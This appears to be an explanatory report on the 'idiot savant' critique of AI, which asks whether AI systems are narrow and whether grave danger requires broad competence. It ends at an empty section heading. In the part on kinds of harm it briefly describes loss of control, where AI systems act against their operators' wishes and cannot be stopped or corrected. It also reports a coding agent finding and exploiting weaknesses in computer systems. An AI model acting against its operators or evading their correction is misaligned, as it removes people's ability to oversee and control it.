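# The "idiot savant" critique of AI, and whether danger requires versatility

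## What the critique claims

The "idiot savant" critique of artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that AI systems excel at particular tasks, fail outside them, and need people to adapt them to each new one. Its standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. People who hold this view often also claim that a system without broad competence cannot be a grave danger, but the two claims are logically independent.

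The phrase predates the match. In the glossary to his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined an idiot savant as a system or person "highly skilled in a small task area but impaired in other areas of functioning". He took the term from psychiatry, and his human examples were people who could multiply very large numbers in their heads. In a later version of the entry, he gave Deep Blue as the machine example. The term is offensive, and "savant syndrome" has replaced it for people, as the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Outside quotations, this report uses "savant system", a name they take from the philosopher Susan Schneider, for a system far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others.

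In 1997, calling Deep Blue an "idiot savant" was a claim about safety as well as skill. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, divided commentators on its match with Kasparov into "alarmists", who saw Deep Blue as the first of an army of superhuman intellects, and "deflationists", who saw it as an overgrown cash register. The deflationists were the ones who compared it to a savant. If Deep Blue was a savant, Kasparov could shrug off his defeat, and nobody had to fear that machines were about to subjugate humanity.

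Deflationists gave two reasons for calling Deep Blue an idiot savant. One was that it searched blindly. Its 256 special processors examined almost a quarter of a billion moves a second, while Kasparov considered at most a few hundred lines of play. The other was that it lacked range and could not even play checkers. Van Gelder traced this second argument to René Descartes, who held that a machine can do something human-like very well only because someone designed it for that thing, and that the same design keeps it from doing anything else.

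The complaint about blind search is the weaker one, and the critique does not need it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but only because it was so narrow that it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the complaint about search, arguing that any real explanation of intelligence must end in small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the same is true of explanations based on neurons. Van Gelder added that search alone cannot produce good chess. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so the possible sequences soon outnumber the particles in the universe, and a strong player has to know which of them to ignore. Deep Blue had that knowledge in the form of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which applied only to chess and which a team that included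 an international grandmaster spent years refining.

Commentators later described other famous machines in the same way. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* classed Deep Blue, Watson (IBM's question-answering system), and AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's Go program) as single-purpose machines. Watson needed tuning for each new domain. AlphaGo had a more general architecture but still contained a good deal of hand-crafted knowledge.

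### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the argument (which the AI researcher Alan Bundy has also defended) runs as follows:

1. AI systems are competent only in narrow areas.
2. People do the work of moving them to new areas.
3. Grave danger requires competence across many areas.
4. So present systems, and their near successors, are not a grave danger.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough to cover present systems, and premise 2 extends the argument to their successors. If a team of experts must work for years to add each new area, versatility (the range of domains in which one system performs competently) can grow only as fast as people do that work, and there will be plenty of warning. Without premise 2, a system could be narrow this year and broad the next.

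That makes the second half of the conclusion a forecast, and forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Van Gelder thought that common sense, the intelligence needed for ordinary conversation, might take centuries to build. He thought engineers would first have to work out what an ordinary person knows and how the mind organises it, then build the same principles into a machine, much as the Deep Blue team had done with chess. Less than thirty years later, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed extended open-ended conversation among the things that AI could already do. Developers had achieved this by training systems on huge amounts of text, without the theory of common sense that van Gelder had thought necessary. His error shows how badly an estimate of the remaining work can miss when it assumes that the method will stay the same, though it does not show that premise 2 is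 false of today's systems.

Premise 3 usually goes unstated, perhaps because both camps of 1997 took it for granted. The alarmists feared a machine like HAL, the murderous ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which van Gelder described as a general-purpose intelligence. Van Gelder rejected the idea that Deep Blue was witless, but he too concluded that machines would stay under human dominion until someone solved the problem of common sense. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about AI, came close to the premise in a 2014 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He wrote that further "profound issues" arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". So a person can hold premise 3 and still be very worried about AI, because the premise is reassuring only to someone who also believes premise 1.

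Premises 1 and 2 are claims about AI systems, which researchers can check with tests of skill and records of how engineers spend their time. Premise 3 is about danger, so measuring how broad today's systems are does not test it. Assessing it means working out which abilities a given harm requires, and whether the AI system must have them all or can rely on people and other tools for some.

A person can therefore reject one premise and keep the others. Someone who comes to think that current AI systems are broad gives up premise 1 but may well keep premise 3, and then has more reason for concern than before. Another person might reject premise 3 because they think a system with a single skill, such as designing pathogens, could do enormous harm. They may still agree that every existing system is a savant that engineers must adapt by hand.

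Premises 1 and 2 are also independent of each other. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, an open letter in the style of *The Batch* from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, grants that the systems behind today's chatbots are general to a degree, but still describes the work of improving their knowledge as piecemeal and laborious. It therefore accepts premise 2 without the strong form of premise 1. The reverse is also possible. A system might be competent in one field today and yet able to train itself for the next without an engineer, in which case premise 1 would be true of it only until it did so.

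An opponent who refutes premise 3 removes one reason to think present systems are safe, but still has to show that the danger is real. The systems might be safe for some other reason, for instance because their developers guard them well.

The word "narrow" is another weak point in the argument. The conclusion follows only if the breadth that systems lack under premise 1 is the same breadth that danger requires under premise 3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that there is no sharp break between narrow and general, since every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some degree. A system that is excellent at programming, mathematics and persuasion but hopeless at everything else is much narrower than a person, so premise 1 sounds true of it. Whether it is safe depends on whether those three skills suffice for the harm in question, and a comparison with human versatility does not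 settle that. Bostrom's "across the board" is a very high standard, and a system could fall well short of it while being competent in many areas.

### Three things that "general" can mean

Disputes about premises 1 and 2 often depend on what "general" means, and the word has at least three meanings. It can mean that a system does many tasks now, that it learns new tasks from little data or practice, or that it takes on new tasks with little human help.

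Researchers already distinguish between doing a task and learning one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the AI researcher François Chollet with observing in 2019 that his field wavers between defining intelligence as success at specific tasks and defining it as adaptability across environments. Psychologists draw a similar line in people between crystallised intelligence (knowledge and skills already acquired) and fluid intelligence (the capacity to reason flexibly about new problems). How much human help a system needs is separate from how much practice it needs, since a system that learns a task from a handful of examples might still need a specialist to choose them, while one that needs millions of practice runs might need no specialist.

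The entry for "multiple experts" in Kurzweil's glossary illustrates the first kind of generality on its own. It describes a group of programs, each highly skilled in its own speciality, which people organise together to cover more ground. Such a group could combine three programs that he also listed: DENDRAL, which worked out the structures of organic compounds; MYCIN, which identified blood infections so that doctors could choose an antibiotic; and Prospector, which helped geologists predict where mineral deposits lay. The combined system would cover chemistry, medicine and geology, but it could not learn a fourth subject at all. To add one, people would have to interview specialists and turn their knowledge into rules, as they had done for the other three.

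Premise 1 concerns the range of tasks that a system does now. Premise 2 concerns human help, which is one part of the adaptation cost (the human work, data and computing needed to make a system competent at a new task). Learning speed matters to both premises, since a system that learns fast does not stay narrow for long and one that learns slowly may need a lot of human help. Premise 3 is ambiguous because "competence across many areas" could mean skills that a system already has or skills that it could learn when needed.

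Needing little help to learn a task is different from needing little direction while performing it, though the two are easily confused. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and treats it as a separate dimension from generality. A self-driving car can have a lot of autonomy and almost no breadth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that it could not submit a valid chess move even if someone held a chessboard in front of its cameras.

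A case for or against premise 1, which looks like the easiest to test, has to rest on performance across a wide range of tasks rather than a list of blunders. The leading systems are uneven, or what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls "jagged". They answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove breadth.

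### How systems learn, and how they can do harm

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from language models, which are programs that learn from and produce text, including computer code. Developers usually train them in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text over an enormous collection of documents, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody selects the individual skills that result. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task or style of answer.

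In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A chess program might be rewarded for winning, and a language model that writes software might be rewarded for code that passes its tests. Developers of language models generally apply this method after pretraining. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from such later stages, although more computing power in the initial training still helps. The difference between pretraining and these later stages matters for premise 2, because pretraining is one large effort that yields many skills at once, whereas fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require someone to supply the examples or the scoring.

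Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bengio tracked progress with benchmarks including SWE-bench, which tests real-world software engineering, and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for elite students. A benchmark score is evidence of what a system can do on those tasks, but not of how much human work went into preparing the system for them. A high score can therefore support the claim that a system is broad without being evidence for or against premise 2.

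Harms from AI also differ in how they come about. Misuse is harm that people use an AI system to cause, as when a fraudster has a model write scam messages. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a system gives wrong medical advice and a patient follows it. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues instead class unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions, treat malicious use as a separate category, and add systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market.

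Premise 3 amounts to a different claim for each kind of harm. In cases of misuse, the person using the system may have the abilities it lacks. A system that is no longer under its operators' control may have nobody to fill the gaps, so the case for requiring breadth is strongest there. Narrowness can even cause accidents, when people give a system a job outside the few things it does well. Someone could consistently accept premise 3 for loss of control and reject it for misuse and accidents.

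## The case that AI systems are savants

Almost twenty years after Deep Blue's match, Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, restated the critique. *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2016) lists what four of the field's most celebrated systems could not do. Deep Blue could not move the pieces on a physical board. Tartan Racing, which won a 2007 contest for self-driving cars, could not play chess. Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could neither play chess nor drive. AlphaGo, which beat the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one, could play only Go. IBM was building versions of Watson for healthcare, publishing and toys, and Bundy expected each to be narrow as well.

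Bundy's explanation was that intelligence has many dimensions, an idea he credited to Aaron Sloman. People who forecast a "singularity", the point at which machines overtake humans, tend to imagine a single scale like IQ, with each animal species at its own point and AI moving steadily along it. On Bundy's view, an AI system can be very high on one dimension and at zero on nearly all the others, a combination found in no animal, so progress in chess brings a machine no closer to driving a car. This view doesn't rule out a machine that improves on many dimensions at once. Bundy doubted that would happen because common-sense reasoning had resisted decades of work, and he had lived through too many waves of hype to expect the latest one to succeed where the others had failed.

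One shortcut would be to connect many narrow programs through what Bundy called a "Big Switch", which sends each task to the program that can handle it. Kurzweil's "multiple experts" were a group of this kind. Bundy thought a switch inadequate because people routinely combine several mental processes in a single task. For example, a nurse who explains a diagnosis to a frightened patient uses medical knowledge, language and a sense of the patient's mood together, and a switch that picks one specialist program would not combine them.

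Bundy expected machines to become less narrow than his four examples, with "areas of dumbness" that would shrink but never disappear, even once scientists understood human thought. Engineers know how birds fly, he noted, but nobody pays for ever more exact copies of birds because aeroplanes already do the job. He likewise expected a "zoo" of machines, each clever enough for its own task, with people coordinating them. The danger he saw was that people would trust such a machine outside its speciality, as when a diagnostic system recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it has no information about. He argued that this threatens individuals but not humanity, unless people give a dumb machine control of weapons of mass destruction, as he feared would happen under a 1983 missile defence plan.

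In a published exchange with Bundy, a reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that four programs that were narrow by design could not show that smart machines are harmless. She pointed to deep learning (training many-layered artificial neural networks), which had brought computer vision and speech recognition close to human performance, and she expected new methods to reduce the need for hand-labelled data. Bundy replied that the narrowness was not just a matter of design, because nobody had yet built a general system, and that her letter showed how easily people extrapolate from spectacular success in one area to success everywhere. His reply was a fair description of the AI of 2017 but a weaker guide to the future because, as with van Gelder's forecast about common sense, the method changed. Abramson was right about labelled data, although the method that mattered most was pretraining on raw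 text, not the one she named.

### Tooby's iron law

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had already offered a reason for the pattern Bundy described. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) proposed that any program that makes a mind smarter about one subject makes it "stupid about others". A brain is tiny compared with the world and all its structure, so evolution favoured shortcuts that were small enough to fit in a brain and still gave useful answers. These shortcuts work by discarding nearly all the information they receive. The information one program can safely ignore when it reads a facial expression may be what another needs to predict where a falling rock will land.

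Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence will not simply appear once computers have enough transistors. In his account, minds become broad by bundling "idiot savants", each specialising in something such as spatial relations, contagion or the mechanics of objects. As the bundle grows, it handles more problems well, but there are always some it fails on, which is almost exactly what Bundy predicted.

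Bundling programs is hard, and Tooby's account describes what a Big Switch lacks. The mind needs to know when each program helps and when it makes things worse. It needs a way to translate between programs that store information in different forms. It also needs rules about which program takes priority. Tooby had faced this last problem halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep climbing to safety. In his view, evolution solved these problems because natural selection tested whole bundles by how well they controlled behaviour.

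Tooby gave no proof or measurement of the iron law, and even if it is true, it supports premise 1 less than it seems to. He describes the human mind as a bundle of savants, yet people are the standard example of versatility. A machine made of specialists could therefore be as versatile as a person if it had enough of them and combined them well. The law would support premise 2 if engineers had to build every specialist by hand, but it doesn't show whether a single training process could produce many of them.

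### Performance, competence and first steps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argued that many people overrate AI because they confuse performance, which is success at one task, with competence, the wider ability that observers infer from it. The inference usually works when applied to people. A stranger who gives clear directions in a foreign city can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. Brooks's counterexample was software that labels photographs. In 2017, such software could label a photo as showing people playing Frisbee in a park, but it could not answer questions that would be easy for a person who gave the same label, such as what shape a Frisbee is, whether anyone can eat one, and whether a three-month-old baby could play.

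A related mistake about progress is the "first-step fallacy", which Mitchell (2021) described in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. It is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, brings general intelligence nearer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed three systems that people had hailed as first steps: Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. She thought they lacked the common sense needed for general intelligence.

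Dreyfus is right to warn that a success in one area is not, on its own, evidence of progress towards breadth. But it is not evidence against such progress either, and some narrow successes do lead to broader systems. GPT-3 only partly belongs on a list of savants with Deep Blue, because developers built much broader systems by extending GPT-3's method, whereas improving Deep Blue's chess did not lead to a chatbot.

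Mitchell also argued that high scores can mislead because systems often learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations in the training data that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. A program can then outscore people on a test of "reading comprehension" without having the general ability that the test's name suggests, and it makes strange errors in situations unlike those in its training data.

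Several of these writers also held premise 2, and in 2017 they had good grounds for it. Brooks wrote that machine learning needed custom input-processing code, training data and learning structure for every new area, and that more than 100 scientists had supported AlphaGo. In *AI Dangers* (2017), a companion piece to Bundy's essay, Dubhashi and Lappin observed that nearly all the recent advances were in narrow tasks and relied on large amounts of labelled data, although most of the world's data is unlabelled.

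Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the systems of the time "AI savants" and estimated that 99 percent of machine learning was human work, as MIT Technology Review reported from a conference in San Francisco. People had to label every example ("this is a dog; this is a cat") and then choose the algorithm. The article gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as "nearly all". His estimate also describes a training method that language models have largely left behind, since pretraining needs no labels.

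### The student who only drilled

A critique based on Deep Blue and photo labeling does not obviously apply to a system that can discuss Frisbees, write software and explain a diagnosis. More recent critics accept that language models can do many things but question how they acquired those abilities.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made this case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men thought the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem ever set, generate variations on them, and train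 on all of it, so it would be unsurprising if the resulting skill didn't carry over to other work.

Sutskever wanted to explain why models do very well on hard tests yet have much less economic effect than their scores would suggest. He described asking a model to fix a bug, watching it introduce a second one, and then seeing the first return when he asked it to fix the second. One possible explanation was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was that reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, requires somebody to decide which tasks to include, and he suspected that developers take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which they want a new model to do well.

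If Sutskever is right, benchmark scores exaggerate breadth, because developers drilled the model on the kinds of tasks being tested. But he offered this as a conjecture, based partly on what he had heard about other companies. Patel also questioned the analogy, suggesting that pretraining might itself amount to 10,000 hours of practice in everything at once, with no need for separate drilling because the material is already in the text. A model drilled in thousands of subjects is not a savant in Bundy's sense, even if it would do poorly in a subject missing from its training. Sutskever's deeper claim, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", is about how they learn, and it could be true even of a system that can already do most of what people do.

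### The argument that specialisation wins

Other critics think that breadth is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even human intelligence is not general. One of them, Yann LeCun, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer plays far better, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

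The paper argues for specialized systems partly because computing power is limited. A system that concentrates its computing power on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same amount over many. Tasks can also interfere with each other during training, an effect called negative transfer, when they need the same limited space in the network or require opposite changes to its internal numbers. The main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made dramatic gains through a design and training specific to that problem. The paper concludes that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be handled by separate AI systems.

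AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but it wasn't compared with an equally well-resourced generalist. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so how much it helps or interferes has to be measured case by case. They allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each input to the right ones, and such a system would be versatile when viewed from the outside.

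A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Goldfeder and colleagues believe that such models already work as collections of specialists, and that developers who use this design are conceding that breadth depends on specialisation. However, *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found a "standing committee" of experts that handles much of the processing whatever the subject. The study grouped exam questions into nine subject areas, ranked the experts in each by how heavily the model relied on them, and looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80 percent of the areas. Routing between experts is therefore weak evidence that a model is a set of separate savants.

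Goldfeder and colleagues want to build a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system would not be a savant either, because even if it were narrow at a given moment, it could acquire whatever skill it lacked. Their goal therefore offers no reassurance to anyone who relies on premise 2 for safety.

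### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, the first of which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The theorems imply that all learning algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose a program must learn which of three mushrooms are poisonous. There are eight possible answers, from all safe to all poisonous. Once the program has seen that the first two are safe, only two answers remain, because the third could be either safe or poisonous. A program that guesses "safe, like the others" is right in one case and wrong in the other, and so is a program that guesses the opposite. If the two cases are equally likely, seeing the first two mushrooms doesn't help predict the third. The same reasoning applies to any number of mushrooms. If all the possible answers are equally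 likely, every learner scores 50 percent on average on the mushrooms it hasn't seen.

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all possible problems are equally likely. In a world like that, past cases would carry no information about new ones, and nobody could learn anything, specialists included. The theorem therefore doesn't show that real learners can gain on one kind of problem only by losing on another, which would make every learner a kind of savant. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorem in this way, to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

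Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the version about searching for good solutions. All methods perform equally well only if the set of problems includes every shuffled version of each problem, with all of them equally likely. Shuffling a problem keeps the same scores but reassigns them among the possible solutions. In planning a delivery route, for instance, swapping two nearby stops on a good route usually gives another decent route, and a search method can exploit that. Shuffling destroys this connection between similar routes and their scores. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

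Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real problems from different fields have something in common. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Almost all possible strings can barely be compressed, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The real datasets they examined could be compressed by far more than that.

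They then took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and fed them to a type of neural network designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the network fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, and they proved limits on its error that accounted for most of its success on new cases. GPT-3 and untrained language models likewise favoured simple number sequences over complex ones. A single learner with a bias towards simple patterns can thus do well in fields that look unrelated.

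In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agreed that the theorems do not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. But he warned that showing some problems are more likely than others is not enough, because an algorithm succeeds only to the degree that it matches the problems it meets. The reply to Goldfeder and colleagues therefore needs evidence about both the algorithms and the world, and the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues supply some of each. The theorems rule out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem. The tasks that people care about, including the dangerous ones, are a tiny and highly structured fraction of those problems, and the theorems do not prevent one system from being good at all of them.

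Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar answer when LeCun dismissed general intelligence as a meaningless idea. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that brains and today's large AI models could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. Of Carlsen, he said the amazing thing was that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

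Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both replies claim too much. Being approximately a Turing machine cannot be what makes a mind versatile, because an ordinary laptop is approximately one too. And a tiny fraction of all possible problems can still include medicine, law, engineering and war. Hassabis's remark about chess is the better argument, because people really do take up activities that evolution never prepared them for.

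### How the predictions have fared

Brooks made the most checkable claim, that no program in 2017 could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That is no longer true. Mitchell, still sceptical about machine understanding, acknowledges in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI systems write complex code, converse on seemingly any topic and have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Chatbots can now easily answer Brooks's Frisbee questions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks in 2026 retired the tables of dated forecasts he had reviewed every year, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

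Later systems also contradicted Bundy's expectation that each machine would automate one narrow task while people coordinated the machines. A single language model now does work that he would have divided among many programs. Tooby's claim that breadth would not come from more computing power has held up little better, since developers got much of that breadth by applying one training method to more text with larger networks. He could reply that the training produces many specialised programs inside the network, but even then, developers do not have to design each one.

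Bundy's more modest prediction, that the areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing, has held up so far. The leading systems still have the uneven abilities that Bengio, Clare and colleagues call "jagged", and Brooks's warning against inferring competence from performance applies to them as much as to photo labels. But the prediction would hold even if a system had only one trivial weakness left, and every human being has weaknesses too, so it cannot show that a system is narrow enough to be harmless.

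The claim about learning is the more serious of the claims that still hold up. In January 2026 Hassabis himself said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). By that year's Google I/O conference he thought it possible within five years. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports both his forecast and the view of Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, that reasoning was becoming steadily more general but models still could not learn from experience. LeCun went further and denied that they are intelligent at all, because he thinks intelligence means handling new problems without having been trained on them. Puzzle tests such as ARC try to measure that ability directly.

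Premise 2 still holds in an altered form. Developers no longer need to label millions of pictures, but according to Sutskever they employ whole teams to produce training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), and they now buy some of that work from outside.

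## The case that general systems have already arrived

Engineers built each of the machines on Bundy's list for one job, and adapting any of them to a second would have required new data, new code and probably a new design. Pretrained language models, by contrast, can attempt a new task without retraining. A user describes the task in the prompt, the text that the model receives, or includes a few worked examples there.

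### Learning from a prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, made this way of working famous. It had about 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, according to Mitchell's 2026 essay in The Yale Review. OpenAI trained it only to continue text. A user who wanted a translation could type several English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then one more English word. The most likely continuation is the French for the last word, so a good prediction is also a correct translation. The examples don't change the model's parameters. They affect the answer only because they are in the prompt, so the model keeps nothing from them when the user starts a new prompt.

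Language models can perform a new task from a prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. It is "few-shot" when the prompt contains examples and "zero-shot" when it only describes the task. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, gives the example of a prompt that defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. "Push" and "pull" are one such pair. An engineer using 2016 methods would first have had to collect labelled equiantonyms.

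Adapting the model to a task like this takes a minute of typing, so premise 2 is false for such tasks. It may still hold for others, because a prompt draws on abilities the model already has. A skill that takes long practice usually requires more training, which is why developers employ the teams that Sutskever described.

Users of a 2026 system rarely need to supply examples, because developers now train models to follow instructions. They also put the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, said that the company's best coding agent could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, or could find and exploit weaknesses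 in computer systems, as reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

### The argument from breadth

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, claimed that that year's models already had the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI with roughly the range of human abilities. They listed five ways in which the models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input they accepted (such as images and sound), the languages they used, and their capacity to learn from a prompt. Their argument depends mostly on the last of these. They would call a system narrow even if engineers had trained it on many tasks, because the engineers chose those tasks in advance. A model that learns from a prompt can attempt tasks its designers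 never thought of.

They limited the claim to information tasks that people can do, can state and answer in words, and can score. That excludes folding laundry and, arguably, comforting a friend.

They compared the models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945, to explain how the models could be general despite their many mistakes. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but it could run loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose in a way that earlier calculating machines were not. Later computers were much better but no more general. A system with no flaws, not even human ones, would be a superintelligence, which they regarded as a separate project.

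The comparison shows that a general machine can be a bad one. But mathematicians can prove that a computer with loops and conditional instructions will run any program, given enough memory and time. Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model can do any task someone describes to it, so people can find out how general it is only by trying it.

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a similar case in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they looked for breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They argued that critics often demand things that general intelligence does not require, such as perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has. They said it also does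 not have to work like a human mind or surpass one.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the evidence by how demanding it is. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. Researchers at the same university had found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test, where they chat by text and guess who is human, took GPT-4.5 for a person 73 percent of the time. The middle tier is expert achievement, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the expert tier. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they added that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

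They answered concerns about the models' strange errors by pointing to human ones. Language models "hallucinate", which means they state falsehoods, such as citations to papers that do not exist, with complete confidence. People have false memories and cognitive biases, and are often just as confident about them.

This is a good reply to the view that generality requires freedom from error, but a weaker one to the complaint that the models make errors no person would make. Elisa Freschi, one of the philosophers who commented on the article at Daily Nous, objected that human and model mistakes are completely different. Another reader noted that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors come without warning. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model, but a system can be unreliable in unfamiliar ways and still be competent in many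 fields.

### Is it only coverage?

Critics reply that a model can look general because its training data covers nearly everything people think to ask. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) briefly argues that a model may beat people at a task because its training included many examples, then fail at a puzzle with a new twist that people would adapt to.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made the same argument against Chen and colleagues. They think even high scores on many benchmarks are not enough, because developers increasingly train models for the tests, as Sutskever also suspected. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but that does not show that they could reason flexibly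 about anything else.

Some test results support the critics. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. She also describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse with such additions. Both findings illustrate how coverage can mislead, but they are weaker evidence of how much it misleads now, because the models tested have since been replaced.

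How much the objection proves also depends on what the training data has to cover. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, set out to train a language model on nothing but solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Each "sentence" gave a starting position followed by the moves that solved it, so predicting the next word meant choosing the next move. The puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable positions. A model that reliably solved new ones could not be relying on memorized solutions. It would have a real skill, but only at this puzzle. So a critic who says that a model has merely seen many similar problems may be conceding that it has the skill and denying only that the skill extends further.

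Memory alone also cannot explain a solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). The main logical breakthrough came from the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, say that such proofs mostly reflect rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques. That may be true, but it is also true of much of human mathematics.

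### Savants that are also general

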